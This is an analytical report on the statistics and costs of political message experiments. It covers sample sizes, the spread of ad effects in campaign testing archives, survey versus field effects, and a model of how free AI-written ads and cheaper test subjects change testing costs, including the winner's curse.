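# Forecasting the cost and scale of automated persuasion experiments on real populations

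## What is a mass message experiment, and what does one have to pay for?

A message experiment tests persuasion by dividing people at random into groups, showing each group a different message, and comparing what the groups then believe or do. Political scientists have run these experiments on American voters since at least the 1990s, campaigns began using them in earnest around 2008, and social media companies have run them on tens of millions of users at a time. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the messages almost free to write and may make them cheaper to test. Writing is only one of the expenses, so whether the whole experiment becomes cheap depends on the others.

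### Two ads and a placebo

Suppose a campaign has two video ads, A and B, and recruits 3,000 voters. A computer randomly assigns each voter to one of three groups of 1,000. One group watches ad A, another watches ad B, and the third watches a placebo, a video of the same length about an unrelated topic, such as recycling. Everyone then answers the same question about how they will vote. The treatment effect of a message is the average change it causes compared with the placebo. If 50 percent of the placebo group support the candidate, against 52 percent of the ad A group and 53 percent of the ad B group, the campaign would estimate a treatment effect of 2 percentage points for A and 3 for B.

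The groups also differ by chance, because random assignment will put a few more of the candidate's supporters in one group than in another. The resulting gap, called sampling error, has nothing to do with the ads. For a difference between two groups of n people, its typical size, called the standard error, is √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who support the candidate. If p is one half and n is 1,000, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. An ad with no effect would therefore differ from the placebo by 2 points or more, in either direction, more than a third of the time, so the campaign has learned very little from its 3,000 interviews.

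Statisticians usually ask for enough people to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, while limiting false alarms to 5 percent. By that standard, an effect of 10 points needs about 400 people in each group, an effect of 2 points about 9,800, and an effect of 1 point about 39,000. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The effects of political ads are at the small end of this range. *Digital campaigning is a huge part of elections now* (Walsh, 2024) reports that experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential race found small but detectable effects.

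Experimenters can gain some precision by asking people about their party and opinions beforehand, then subtracting whatever those answers predict. If the answers predict three quarters of the variation in vote choice, the experiment still needs about 2,450 people per group, down from 9,800. Choosing between A and B is harder than comparing either with the placebo, because the difference in effect between two competent ads for the same candidate is usually smaller than the effect of either ad.

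### Surveys, the field and the platform

In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to view a message and then answer questions. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some watched an unrelated video, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, and some discussed the question with a chatbot. The teacher's video moved opinion by 0.35 points on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and by 0.20 points five weeks later, among the 3,412 people who came back. A campaign that measured opinion only immediately after the video would have greatly overestimated the lasting effect.

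A survey experiment records the stated attitude of someone who had no choice about watching. It doesn't show whether that person would have watched at home, or whether the attitude affects how they vote. There is some reason to doubt that it affects their vote. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) discusses evidence that voters pick up their party leaders' positions, repeat them to pollsters, and then give them little weight when they vote.

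A field experiment reaches people in their ordinary lives, where they may ignore the message. Turnout is the easiest outcome to study this way in the United States, because public rolls record who voted. *The Death of the Hunch* (Issenberg, 2012) explains that the rolls do not record vote choice, so experimenters who care about it have to interview people. The AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, did this in March 2008. It mailed Ohio members one of three attacks on John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, sent nothing to a control group, and then interviewed about 1,000 people in each group. Support for McCain was around 38 percent in the control group and in the groups that received two of the mailers. Issenberg reports that support was 5.6 points lower among people who received the third, which carried the testimony of a union electrician and navy veteran. The standard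 error for a difference between groups of that size is about 2.1 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, though picking the largest of three effects tends to overstate its size.

That average must include people who threw the letter away, because people who read political mail differ from those who don't, and comparing readers with everyone else would undo the random assignment. But including them dilutes the measured effect. If only one person in five reads the message, a 2-point effect on readers shrinks to 0.4 points across the group, and the experiment needs 25 times as many people to detect it, or about 245,000 per group instead of 9,800.

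Tests inside an advertising platform seem to avoid this, since the company already has an audience and automatically counts clicks, sign-ups or purchases. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* defines the two kinds of test offered by Meta, the owner of Facebook. A lift test compares users who are eligible to see an ad with a control group who get no ad. An A/B test compares versions of an ad and has no control group.

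The A/B tools cost nothing beyond the price of showing the ads, but Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, identify a serious flaw in them. During a test, the platform's algorithm still shows each ad to the users most likely to respond to it. In their example, a landscaper tests one ad about beauty and another about saving water. The algorithm shows the water ad to more nature lovers and the beauty ad to more craft enthusiasts, so the difference in clicks reflects both the messages and the tastes of the two audiences. The less effective message can even get more clicks. Advertisers cannot switch this targeting off, and they cannot correct for it afterwards because they see only totals. Clicks also don't directly measure whether an ad changed anyone's mind.

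Any of these tests can be adaptive, meaning that the experimenter sends more people to the messages that are doing well as the test runs. The usual method, Thompson sampling, starts with equal groups. After each batch of people, the experimenter calculates how likely each message is to be the best and divides the next batch in those proportions: a message with a 70 percent chance of being best gets 70 percent of the people. Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green (2021), in *Adaptive Experimental Design*, found in simulations that this can identify the best message faster, and that the largest gain in precision came from splitting the sample into just two batches. When several messages are about equally good, though, the method may send too many people to one that did well early by luck. It also assigns few people to the control group, so the winner's treatment effect is poorly measured unless the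 experimenter reserves people for that comparison. If opinion drifts during the test, this adds a further bias, because the favoured message gets most of its subjects late (EGAP, *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design*).

### Receiving, accepting and the bill

Political science has a standard description of the gap between survey and field. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, treats a change of opinion as two steps, in which a person receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. To receive a message is to "be exposed to and comprehend" it, in the wording of *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a summary of the theory. Of these two parts of receiving, money can most directly buy exposure, which is whether a person sees or hears the message at all. People who follow politics closely are the most likely to receive a message, but also the best equipped to notice that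 it conflicts with their views and to resist it.

Nearly all research on persuasion by language models has measured acceptance alone, Chen and colleagues point out, because the researchers paid for reception in advance by hiring the audience. A campaign has no such audience. Its bill has three parts: writing the messages, testing them, and delivering the chosen one. With W for the cost of writing, T for testing, d for the price of sending the message to one person, N for the number of people, r for the share who receive it and a for the treatment effect among those who do,

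cost per persuaded voter = (W + T + dN) / (N × r × a).

In an invented example, a campaign spends $20,000 on writing, $30,000 on testing, and 50 cents per person to deliver a message to a million people, half of whom take it in. The effect among them is one percentage point, so the campaign spends $550,000 to persuade 5,000 people, or $110 each. If writing were free, the cost would fall only to $106 each. If testing finds a message with an effect of 1.2 points, the cost falls to about $92 each, with writing still at $20,000.

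A small sender with the same writing and testing costs but only 20,000 people to reach pays $600 per persuaded voter, and free writing would cut that by a third. So the same fall in the price of writing can make a large difference to a local pressure group while barely affecting a presidential campaign. For both, the cost per persuaded voter can't fall below d/(r × a), the price of delivery divided by the share of people persuaded.

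The line between testing and delivery costs depends on the kind of experiment. In a survey experiment, the testing bill is mostly payments to respondents. On a platform, testing and delivery are nearly the same purchase. A field experiment has to cover both delivery and interviews. In February 2012, volunteers for Barack Obama's re-election campaign made about 300,000 phone calls to test one persuasive message, and two days later the campaign polled about 20,000 voters to see whether it had worked, according to Good Authority, a political science website. Writing the script must have cost less than either the calls or the polling.

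### From mailers to sixty million users

Donald Green and Alan Gerber, then both at Yale, ran a series of randomized experiments in Connecticut during the 1998 midterm elections (WGBH, *Can Science Plant Brain Seeds That Make You Vote*, 2013). Campaigns were slow to adopt the method, partly because computing and storage were expensive. In *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (2014), Nickerson and Rogers put more of the blame on consultants, who relied on their contacts and record of wins for work, and few of whom thought statistically.

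Message experiments first became popular on the web, because tests cost so little there. In December 2007 Obama's first presidential campaign showed each of 310,382 visitors to its website one of 24 combinations of a button and a picture or video. The best combination signed up 11.6 percent of visitors, against 8.26 percent for the original page, and the staff's favoured video did worse than every still image. In *Obama's $60 million dollar experiment*, Siroker (2010), who ran the test, credits it with $60 million in extra donations. That sum rests on two strong assumptions, that the advantage held for the rest of the campaign and that the additional people who signed up gave as much on average as everyone else. The difference in sign-ups is beyond doubt, however, because each version had about 13,000 visitors and the gap was about nine times the standard error. By 2012 the campaign had run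 about 500 such tests on its site, according to Optimizely (2013), the testing company that Siroker later founded.

Offline tests gave less clear answers. In 2010 EMILY's List, a group that backs Democratic women, mailed rural independent women in Missouri either purely negative letters about its Senate candidate's opponent or letters comparing the two candidates. After 5,912 interviews, support for its candidate was three points higher among women who got the negative letters than in the control group, and one point higher than among those who got the comparison letters. Issenberg writes that the group now knew that negative mail worked better. If the groups were roughly equal in size, the standard error of each difference would be about 1.5 points. The three-point lead over the control group is therefore suggestive, but the one-point lead over the comparison letters is not evidence that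 negative mail worked better.

Facebook ran a much larger experiment on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections. About 60 million American adults who opened the site saw a notice encouraging them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and the faces of friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,044 saw the notice without the faces, and 613,096 saw no notice. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the faces than among those who saw no notice, with a standard error of 0.17. The notice without faces had no measurable effect on turnout.

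That margin of error is wide for such a large experiment because the control group was small. It held only one user in a hundred, and the researchers matched about one user in ten to a voting record, which left about 60,000 control users for the comparison. Bond and colleagues put the total at 340,000 extra votes, with 60,000 caused directly and 280,000 through the influence of close friends. The second number is less certain because it comes from multiplying a small estimated effect per friend by a huge number of friendships. Relying on clicks would have overstated the effect on turnout, since adding the faces raised clicks on the "I Voted" button by 2.08 points, more than five times its effect on actual voting.

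National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* says the users took part "unwittingly", but few people objected to a reminder to vote. A second turnout experiment, in 2012, covered 120 million users. People objected in 2014, when *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) was published. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had hidden some of the emotional posts that 689,003 people would have seen from their friends. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, an effect so small that only an experiment of that size could have found it.

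The dispute was about consent. The researchers had treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, and Cornell University's ethics board had decided that the project was outside its remit because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, published in July 2014, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, stood by the decision to publish but worried that users had not had a proper chance to agree or opt out. Verma also noted that the federal rules on human subjects did not bind Facebook, a private company. The same dispute arose again in 2025 over AI-written comments on Reddit. Consent requirements slow universities far more than firms, and they would not slow a covert operator at all.

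Facebook paid almost nothing to deliver its notice because it owned the page where the notice appeared. Everyone else has to buy, earn or steal attention, and a language model does not obviously make attention cheaper. The cost of writing messages has already fallen. The cost of testing them could also fall if clicks, or simulated respondents (language models that answer as a person of a given kind would), can replace paid human subjects. The forecasting problem is to estimate how far the total cost will fall if the cost of delivery stays the same, and who will gain most. The candidates are campaigns rich enough to spread the cost of one test over millions of voters, small groups that could never afford a copywriter, the platforms, and influence operations, which try to shift opinion while hiding who is behind the effort.

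## How much does a campaign gain by testing its messages first?

Testing saves a campaign money only if messages differ in how well they work. The invented campaign in the previous section saved money because its test found a message a fifth more effective than the original. If all competent ads for a candidate had the same treatment effect, there would be no better message to find, and the $30,000 spent on the test would be wasted. The value of testing therefore depends on the spread of effects, which is the standard deviation of the true effects of different messages. For a long time, outsiders had little idea how large this spread was, because campaigns keep most of their results private and researchers often don't publish experiments that found no effect.

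### How much ads differ

The best evidence comes from Swayable, a company that tests ads for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in the United States. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every test of a candidate's video ads that Swayable ran during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The 146 experiments covered 617 ads from 51 campaigns and had about 500,000 respondents. Campaigns could not withhold embarrassing results. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, but the company had agreed to let the academics publish whatever they concluded from the raw data.

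Each test was a survey experiment. People recruited online watched one of the campaign's ads or a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers converted the ratings to a 0 to 100 scale, and a "point" below is a point on that scale. Counting people as simply for or against the candidate gave similar results. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

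| Elections | Average people per ad | Average effect on vote choice | Spread of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 479 | 2.27 (1.60 to 2.94) | 1.42 (0.90 to 1.99) |
| 2020, below the presidency | 348 | 1.18 (0.86 to 1.51) | 0.47 (0.00 to 0.85) |
| 2020, presidential | 717 | 0.85 (0.69 to 1.00) | 0.34 (0.14 to 0.50) |

In the presidential race, a fairly good ad (one standard deviation above the average) moved vote choice by about 1.2 points and a fairly weak one by about 0.5. The paper's text gives the 2018 spread as 1.5 points. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* recomputes the paper's numbers from the deposited data and corrects this to 1.4, which changes none of its conclusions. This checks only the arithmetic, not whether the ads of 2024 or 2026 differed from one another as much as those of 2018.

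The spread is harder to estimate than the average, because ads with identical effects would still produce different results by chance. Real differences and sampling error add up as squares:

variance of the results = (spread of true effects)² + (standard error)².

Suppose a hundred ads each have a standard error of 1 point, and their results have a standard deviation of 1.12 points. The variance of the results is 1.25. Sampling error accounts for 1 of that, which leaves 0.25 for real differences, so the standard deviation of the true effects is 0.5 points. An analyst can work this out without knowing which ads are the good ones. Hewitt and colleagues used a more careful version called a random-effects meta-analysis, which gives each ad its own standard error and accounts for ads in the same experiment sharing a placebo group. In tests on simulated ads with identical effects, the method wrongly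 detected differences about 5 percent of the time, as it should. Among the real ads, they found clear differences in 2018 and in the 2020 presidential race. The evidence was borderline in the other 2020 races, where chance alone would produce that much variation about one time in twenty.

Another weakness of the 2018 figures is that some respondents skipped the vote question or answered "no opinion", and people in the placebo groups did so more often, perhaps because they had never heard of the candidate. This could distort the average effect, but it should matter less for the spread between ads, because it shifts the estimated effects of all the ads in one test by about the same amount.

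Many of the individual tests were too small to be much help in choosing an ad. If background questions predict three quarters of the variation in vote choice, as in the earlier example, then with 717 people per ad the sampling error in each ad's result is about 0.9 points, nearly three times the spread among presidential ads. A test of that size would pick the better of two randomly chosen presidential ads only about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

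A second large set of tests seems at first to contradict the archive. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran the 2016 experiments on 34,000 people that Walsh described, and reported them in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they showed current presidential ads to a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans, testing 49 ads in 59 experiments overall. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 points, with a standard error of the same size. Attack ads did about as well as promotional ads, and candidates' ads did about as well as those from outside groups. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. Coppock and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that every ad had the same effect.

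However, failing to find differences here is weak evidence that there were none. Each week's sample was split among three or four groups, so by the same assumption as before, a single comparison had a standard error of around 2 points, too large to detect a spread of 0.3 points. The average of 0.7 is close to the 0.85 in Swayable's presidential tests, and the two sets of results are compatible. Together they rule out the possibility that presidential campaigns have a few ads with enormous effects.

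### Picking the winner without a test

A campaign would not need to test its ads if it could pick out the best one by watching them. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether the usual theories about what makes an ad persuasive could identify the better ads. Research assistants rated every ad on features such as tone, messenger, emotional appeal, factual content, production quality and pushiness. The researchers then looked for features that went with larger effects.

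Almost no ad feature had a consistent effect from one set of elections to the next. In 2018, ads that tried to make viewers angry moved vote choice by about 3 points more than other ads. In the two sets of 2020 races, the differences were 0.4 and 0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Among ads that contained facts, those with new facts did 1.2 points worse on the candidate's favourability in 2018 and 1.0 point better in the 2020 races below the presidency. Hewitt and colleagues found only one consistent pattern out of a possible 39. Pushier ads improved favourability more in both sets of 2020 races, though they did not do the same for vote choice. This finding is hard to use because the assistants seldom agreed on which ads were pushy.

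Within a single election, the features were sometimes informative. By the corrected figures, the main ones together explained 39 percent of the variation in effects on vote choice in the 2020 races below the presidency, but none in the presidential race. To use them, a campaign would have to know in advance which features would matter that year. Campaigns also chose these features themselves, so the correlations may not reflect cause and effect. If struggling candidates run more attack ads, for instance, attack ads may look weak for reasons unrelated to their tone.

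Professional judgment is not a substitute for testing. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked practitioners and members of the public to predict which political messages would work best. According to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, the study used 172 messages, all of them text, and both groups did barely better than chance. Such scores should be read with caution because the test results used to judge the predictions are themselves noisy. Somebody who knew the true effect of every presidential ad in the Swayable archive would still disagree with a 717-person test nearly four times in ten. This noise could explain the professionals' low score, but not why they did no better than the public.

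Experts did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages about wearing masks. The forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. But all the groups overestimated the effects, a mistake that leads a campaign to recruit too few test subjects. Seven messages on one public health question are also much weaker evidence than 172 political ones, so it is safer for a campaign to assume that its consultants cannot pick the most effective message.

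### What a test is worth in votes

Hewitt and colleagues used the archive to simulate the choice facing a candidate for the US Senate, who can spend money on airtime or on finding a better ad to air. They relied on an earlier estimate by the political scientists Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw that an average television ad wins one net vote for every $200 of airtime. They also used rough figures from practitioners of $15,000 to make an ad and $2.50 for each test subject. From the archive, they took the spread of effects, which is 0.51 times the average effect.

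The simulation draws a true effect for each ad the campaign might make, then adds random error to produce the test result the campaign would see. The error shrinks as the number of test subjects grows. The campaign then spends all its remaining money airing the ad with the best result. If that ad is truly 50 percent better than average, each vote costs $133 instead of $200. If the ad only did well because of random error, the campaign may have paid for the test and gained nothing. Hewitt and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times for each combination of number of ads and number of subjects, and looked for the combination that won the most votes.

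A rough version fits on paper. If a campaign tests k ads and airs the one with the best result, that ad should beat the average ad by a fraction

gain = (τ/μ) × m × τ/√(τ² + s²),

where μ is the average effect, τ is the spread, and s is the sampling error in each ad's result. The number m is how far the best of k random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two ads, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The last term is a discount for noise, equal to 1 if the test is perfect and close to 0 if it is tiny.

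A campaign with $1 million that makes one ad and does no testing has $985,000 for airtime and wins about 4,900 votes. If it instead makes five ads for $75,000 and tests them on 18,000 people for $45,000, it has $880,000 left for airtime. With 3,600 people per ad, s is about 0.4 points. Averaged over the three sets of elections, μ is about 1.4 and τ about 0.7, so the noise discount is 0.87 and the chosen ad should be about 52 percent better than average. The campaign then wins about 6,700 votes. Making and testing the five ads took 12 percent of the budget and added roughly 1,700 votes, even with less airtime. More than half of the extra spending went on making ads, the cost that AI is most likely to reduce.

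The full simulation gives similar answers. For budgets between $500,000 and $5 million, the best share to spend on making and testing ads is 10 to 13 percent. That share would rise to 13 to 17 percent if the spread in ads' effects were about as large as the average effect, and fall to zero if ads hardly differed. Testing gains 1,581 votes for a campaign with $1 million and 15,197 for one with $5 million.

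A campaign with five times the money gains nearly ten times as many votes from testing, partly because a better ad makes every dollar of airtime more effective and the richer campaign buys more airtime. It can also afford to make more ads and test them on more people, so it ends up with a better ad. Without testing, $5 million wins 25,000 votes, five times as many as $1 million. With testing, $5 million wins about 40,200 votes, about six times the 6,600 that $1 million wins. Testing lowers the cost per vote to $152 for the smaller campaign and $124 for the larger one. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments increase the influence of money in elections, which follows from their assumptions.

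Two of those assumptions overstate the richer campaign's gains. The simulation holds the price of an average vote at $200 no matter how much a campaign spends, but a real campaign would eventually be showing its ad to people who had already seen it many times. The simulation also leaves out the opponent. If both candidates test their ads, much of their gains will cancel out, and each may still have to keep testing to avoid falling behind.

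The least reliable figure is 0.51, the ratio of spread to average. The ratio was about 0.63 in 2018 but only 0.40 in each of the two 2020 groups, so the 2018 races, which have the messiest data, pull it up. With the spread and average from the 2020 races below the presidency, the rough formula gives a gain of about 1,000 votes for the same five-ad test, instead of 1,700. The confidence interval for that spread runs from 0 to 0.85 points. At the low end, the campaign loses about 500 votes by testing, because it gave up airtime to choose between equally persuasive ads. At the high end, it gains nearly 2,800. Testing looks worthwhile for a Senate campaign, but the evidence doesn't support a figure nearly as exact as 1,581.

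### From the survey to the living room

The simulated votes also depend on how much the ads move people who see them at home, which is far less than surveys suggest. At $200 per net vote and about 6 cents to show an ad once to one voter, a campaign gains one net vote for every 3,300 or so showings. That is 0.03 points of the margin between two candidates, or 0.015 points of one candidate's share. The average ad in the 2020 races below the presidency moved vote share by 1.51 points in the survey, about 100 times as much. For presidential ads, the same calculation gives a ratio between 60 and 130, depending on whose estimate of television's effect one uses. The New Republic's *Do political ads even work* reports that Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw concede there are "significant limitations" to what anyone knows about that effect.

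Field experiments suggest that the true effect may be smaller still. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones run with the canvassing organisation Working America. In the published experiments that reached voters within two months of a general election, the average effect on candidate choice was 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate is zero.

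The experiments cannot show whether a campaign would gain from a better ad. They mostly concern letters, phone calls and visits, and judging by the published margins of error, a single mail experiment accounts for about three quarters of the weight in the average. The two television experiments in the group have margins of error of 1.8 and 3.5 points. If a voter saw an ad 20 times and the effects added up, the $200 estimate would imply a change of 0.3 points, which is well inside Kalla and Broockman's interval. Television ads could be winning votes at $200 each or having no effect, and the 0.13-point average would be much the same.

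Their evidence on timing casts more doubt on survey tests. In one experiment, television ads shown long before an election moved opinion by 5.4 points when the researchers measured it immediately, and by −0.2 points when they measured it later. In a mail experiment, the effect fell from 3.0 points to −0.7. Swayable's respondents answered right after watching. If some ads' effects fade faster than others', the ad that does best in the survey may not be the one with the largest effect on election day.

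In field experiments on ballot measures, where voters decide a policy question directly and without party labels, the average effect was 3.2 points. A better message could be worth more to these campaigns than to a Senate candidate, because the same proportional improvement would apply to a larger effect. Kalla and Broockman also report that, in candidate races, Working America ran large field experiments early in the campaign to find out which voters responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on those voters. This apparently worked, but only in some elections.

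The simulation accounts for the gap between survey and field by assuming that every ad's effect shrinks in the same proportion. An ad that does 50 percent better than average in the survey would then also do 50 percent better than average on television. This assumption could fail if some ads' effects fade faster than others', or if a dull but convincing ad does well in the survey but doesn't hold viewers' attention on air. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has tested the assumption.

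This would be very hard to test. Two ads that differ by half of the average effect would differ by 0.0075 points per showing. By the standard used in the previous section, detecting that difference would take about 700 million people in each group, twice the population of the United States. If the effects added up, showing each person the ad twenty times would reduce this to about 1.7 million per group. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) compared digital ads in the field, with more than 1.1 million impressions and actual votes as the outcome. *Errata on Coppock, Green and Porter (2022)* reprints an analysis by ZIP code that adjusts for past results. The estimated effect on the Democratic share was an increase of 0.6 points for one video and a decrease of 0.3 for the other, with standard errors of 0.9 and 1.3, which are too large for a campaign to rank the two ads.

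The indirect evidence is more encouraging. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2021 review by O'Keefe, in which the messages that did best in surveys also tended to do best at changing behaviour. They also reanalysed policy ads that other researchers had tested twice, six months apart, and found that ads that did better the first time tended to do better again. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck likewise found no significant change in the effects of ads they tested in several different weeks of 2016. These repeated tests were all surveys, so they show that a winning ad can keep winning in surveys, which is necessary but not sufficient for testing to help a real campaign.

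Testing can be worth its cost even if an ad's effect in a survey only loosely predicts its effect on air. Let r be the correlation between an ad's true effects in the two settings, and suppose the spread of effects relative to their average is the same in both. The gain from testing is then multiplied by r. In the five-ad example, the campaign breaks even if r is about 0.23. With the smaller spread of the 2020 races below the presidency, it breaks even if r is about 0.35. If r were 0.5, the campaign in the original example would gain about 600 votes instead of 1,700, at a total cost per vote of about $180.

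## How much cheaper is an experiment when writing is free?

In the Senate example, the campaign spent $75,000 making five ads and $45,000 testing them. If AI made the ads for free, the $120,000 total would fall by more than 60 percent. But the campaign would then have reason to make more ads, and each extra ad needs its own group of test subjects, whom the campaign still has to pay. The saving therefore depends on how many ads are worth making at each price.

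The calculations below use a small model to work out how much cheaper an experiment is when writing is free. They are original to this report, but the main inputs come from Hewitt and colleagues' archive of campaign ads.

### Choosing the best of K messages

Suppose a campaign has K messages, and their true effects follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation t, which is the spread of effects. The campaign divides N subjects equally among the messages and then shows everyone the message that tested best. Let s be the standard deviation of one subject's answer, which reflects how much people differ for reasons unrelated to the message. The expected true effect of the chosen message is

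m + t × M(K) / √(1 + s²K/(Nt²)).

This is the rough formula from the previous section, written in points and with the number of subjects included. The letters m and s had other meanings there. Here m is the average message's effect, and t × M(K) is what a perfect test would add. M(K), the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard bell curve, is 1.27 for six draws, 1.63 for twelve and 2.25 for fifty. It grows slowly, rising by only 0.26 between fifty messages and a hundred. Dividing by the square root applies the discount for noise. Each message gets N/K subjects, so the square of its sampling error is s²K/N. If this squared error equals t², the campaign gets 71 percent of the gain from a perfect test.

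As before, the variances of the real differences and the sampling error add, so the test results have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²K/N). The best result should lie M(K) of these standard deviations above m, but only part of this lead is real. When both sources of variation follow bell curves, the best estimate of a message's true effect keeps a fraction t²/(t² + s²K/N) of the message's measured lead over the average. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) uses this standard result to work out what a business experiment is worth. Multiplying the best result's lead by this fraction gives the second term of the formula.

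The model has no placebo group, because subtracting the same placebo result from every message would not change their ranking. A campaign that also wants to know how well the best message works has to pay for more subjects to form a placebo group.

### What free writing buys

For the 2020 races below the presidency, m is 1.18 points and t is 0.47. An ad costs $15,000 and a test subject $2.50. The $15,000 pays for a finished video, so "free writing" here means that AI produces the whole ad, not just the script. Suppose the campaign has $250,000 to make and test ads, and s is 50 points, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly divided. The table also includes a hypothetical price of 25 cents per subject, which might be possible if clicks or simulated respondents could replace paid people. The last column gives the smallest budget needed to find a winner as good as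 the one in the first row.

| Price of an ad | Price of a subject | Best number of ads | Subjects per ad | Winner's expected effect | Cost of an equally good winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $2.50 | 6 | 10,700 | 1.59 | $250,000 |
| Free | $2.50 | 12 | 8,300 | 1.68 | $139,000 |
| $15,000 | $0.25 | 10 | 40,000 | 1.82 | $91,000 |
| Free | $0.25 | about 50 | 20,000 | 2.02 | $14,000 |

If writing ads is free, an equally good experiment costs 44 percent less. If the campaign spends the saving on a bigger test instead, it can test twice as many ads, but the winner improves by only 5 percent because human attention still limits testing. Making subjects ten times cheaper improves the winner by 14 percent, even if ads still cost $15,000 each. Together, the two changes raise the winner's effect by 0.43 points, more than the sum of their separate gains, because a campaign with plenty of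 free ads can make better use of cheap subjects.

If an average ad costs $200 per vote won, and all ads' effects shrink by the same proportion between the survey and television, the winning ad in the first row costs $148 in airtime per vote. Making writing free lowers this to $141, and making subjects cheap as well would lower it to $117.

When writing is free and subjects cost $2.50 each, testing any number of ads from 8 to 20 gives a winner within about 0.015 points of the best result. The spread in the ads' effects matters much more. Free writing would raise the winner's effect from 2.16 to 2.40 points if the spread were at the top of its confidence interval, 0.85 points, and would add nothing if it were at the bottom.

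All of these tests are too small by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a half-point difference between two ads would take about 157,000 people per ad. But a campaign choosing among ads has to air one of them anyway, and a noisy test is still better than a guess. Azevedo and colleagues give an example in which the usual standard loses money. A firm can test an idea on up to 1,000 business units. It expects the idea to reduce revenue, but the idea might turn out well. If testing on all 1,000 units would cost 1 percent of revenue, the most profitable test uses about 110. The conventional calculation gives about 890, and a firm that follows it and applies the usual significance rule loses 0.5 percent of revenue on average instead of gaining 0.16 percent.

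### The winner's curse

The message that tests best is usually both good and lucky, so its measured effect is too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In the example with twelve free ads, the winner's measured effect would average 2.36 points, but its true effect would average only 1.68.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish two versions of this error. The first is the gap between the winner's result and its own true effect, which is 0.68 points here. The second is the gap between the winner's result and the true effect of the best message in the test. That true effect would average 1.95 points, which makes the second gap 0.41 points. The difference between the gaps, 0.27 points, is what the campaign loses by sometimes choosing the wrong message, a loss they call regret.

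Free writing makes the winner's curse worse if it leads the campaign to test too many messages. Suppose the campaign spreads the same 100,000 subjects over 100 free ads. The winner appears to have an effect of 5.3 points, but its true effect averages 1.52, which is less than the campaign would have got by paying for six ads. With 1,000 ads and 100 subjects each, the winner appears to move vote choice by more than 17 points but actually moves it by 1.3. A report that an AI system has found an extraordinarily persuasive message therefore means little unless it gives the number of messages tested and the number of people who saw each one.

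The campaign can correct its forecast by shrinking the winning ad's result toward the average. With twelve ads, it should keep about 42 percent of the winner's lead over the average. This does not change which ad wins, because every ad had the same number of subjects. In simulations, Berman and colleagues likewise found that taking the message with the highest result worked well for choosing a message, but that its result could be a poor forecast. When the messages were similar, cross-fitting, which uses some of the subjects to pick the winner and the others to measure it, gave the least biased forecasts.

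Testing the winner again on new people also removes the bias, but measuring its effect against a placebo with a standard error of half a point would take 40,000 more subjects and cost $100,000. A researcher trying to find out how persuasive AI-written messages are has to spend this money, while a campaign that only needs to choose an ad does not.

### Getting more from each subject

Good baseline questions, like those in the earlier examples, would cut s from 50 to 25, which is as good as having four times as many subjects. At $15,000 per ad, the best plan would then be to make about nine ads, and the winner's expected effect would be 1.74 points. So a campaign that pays for its ads and has good baseline questions does better than one with free ads and no baseline questions. A campaign with free ads and good baseline questions would test about 26 ads, and the winner's expected effect would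 be 1.89 points.

Some researchers ask people the same opinion question before and after the message and analyse the change, as *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) does in one of its analyses. Subtracting the earlier answer halves the noise only if the correlation between the two answers is about 0.88. If the correlation is below 0.5, subtracting adds noise.

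A fourfold gain may be hard to get in practice. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's predictions of how users will respond. In simulated tests, the method matched the accuracy of an ordinary A/B test with 39 to 51 percent of the traffic. This is like doubling the number of subjects, or a little more. In the example where writing is free and s is 50, doubling the subjects would raise the winner's effect from 1.68 to 1.78 points.

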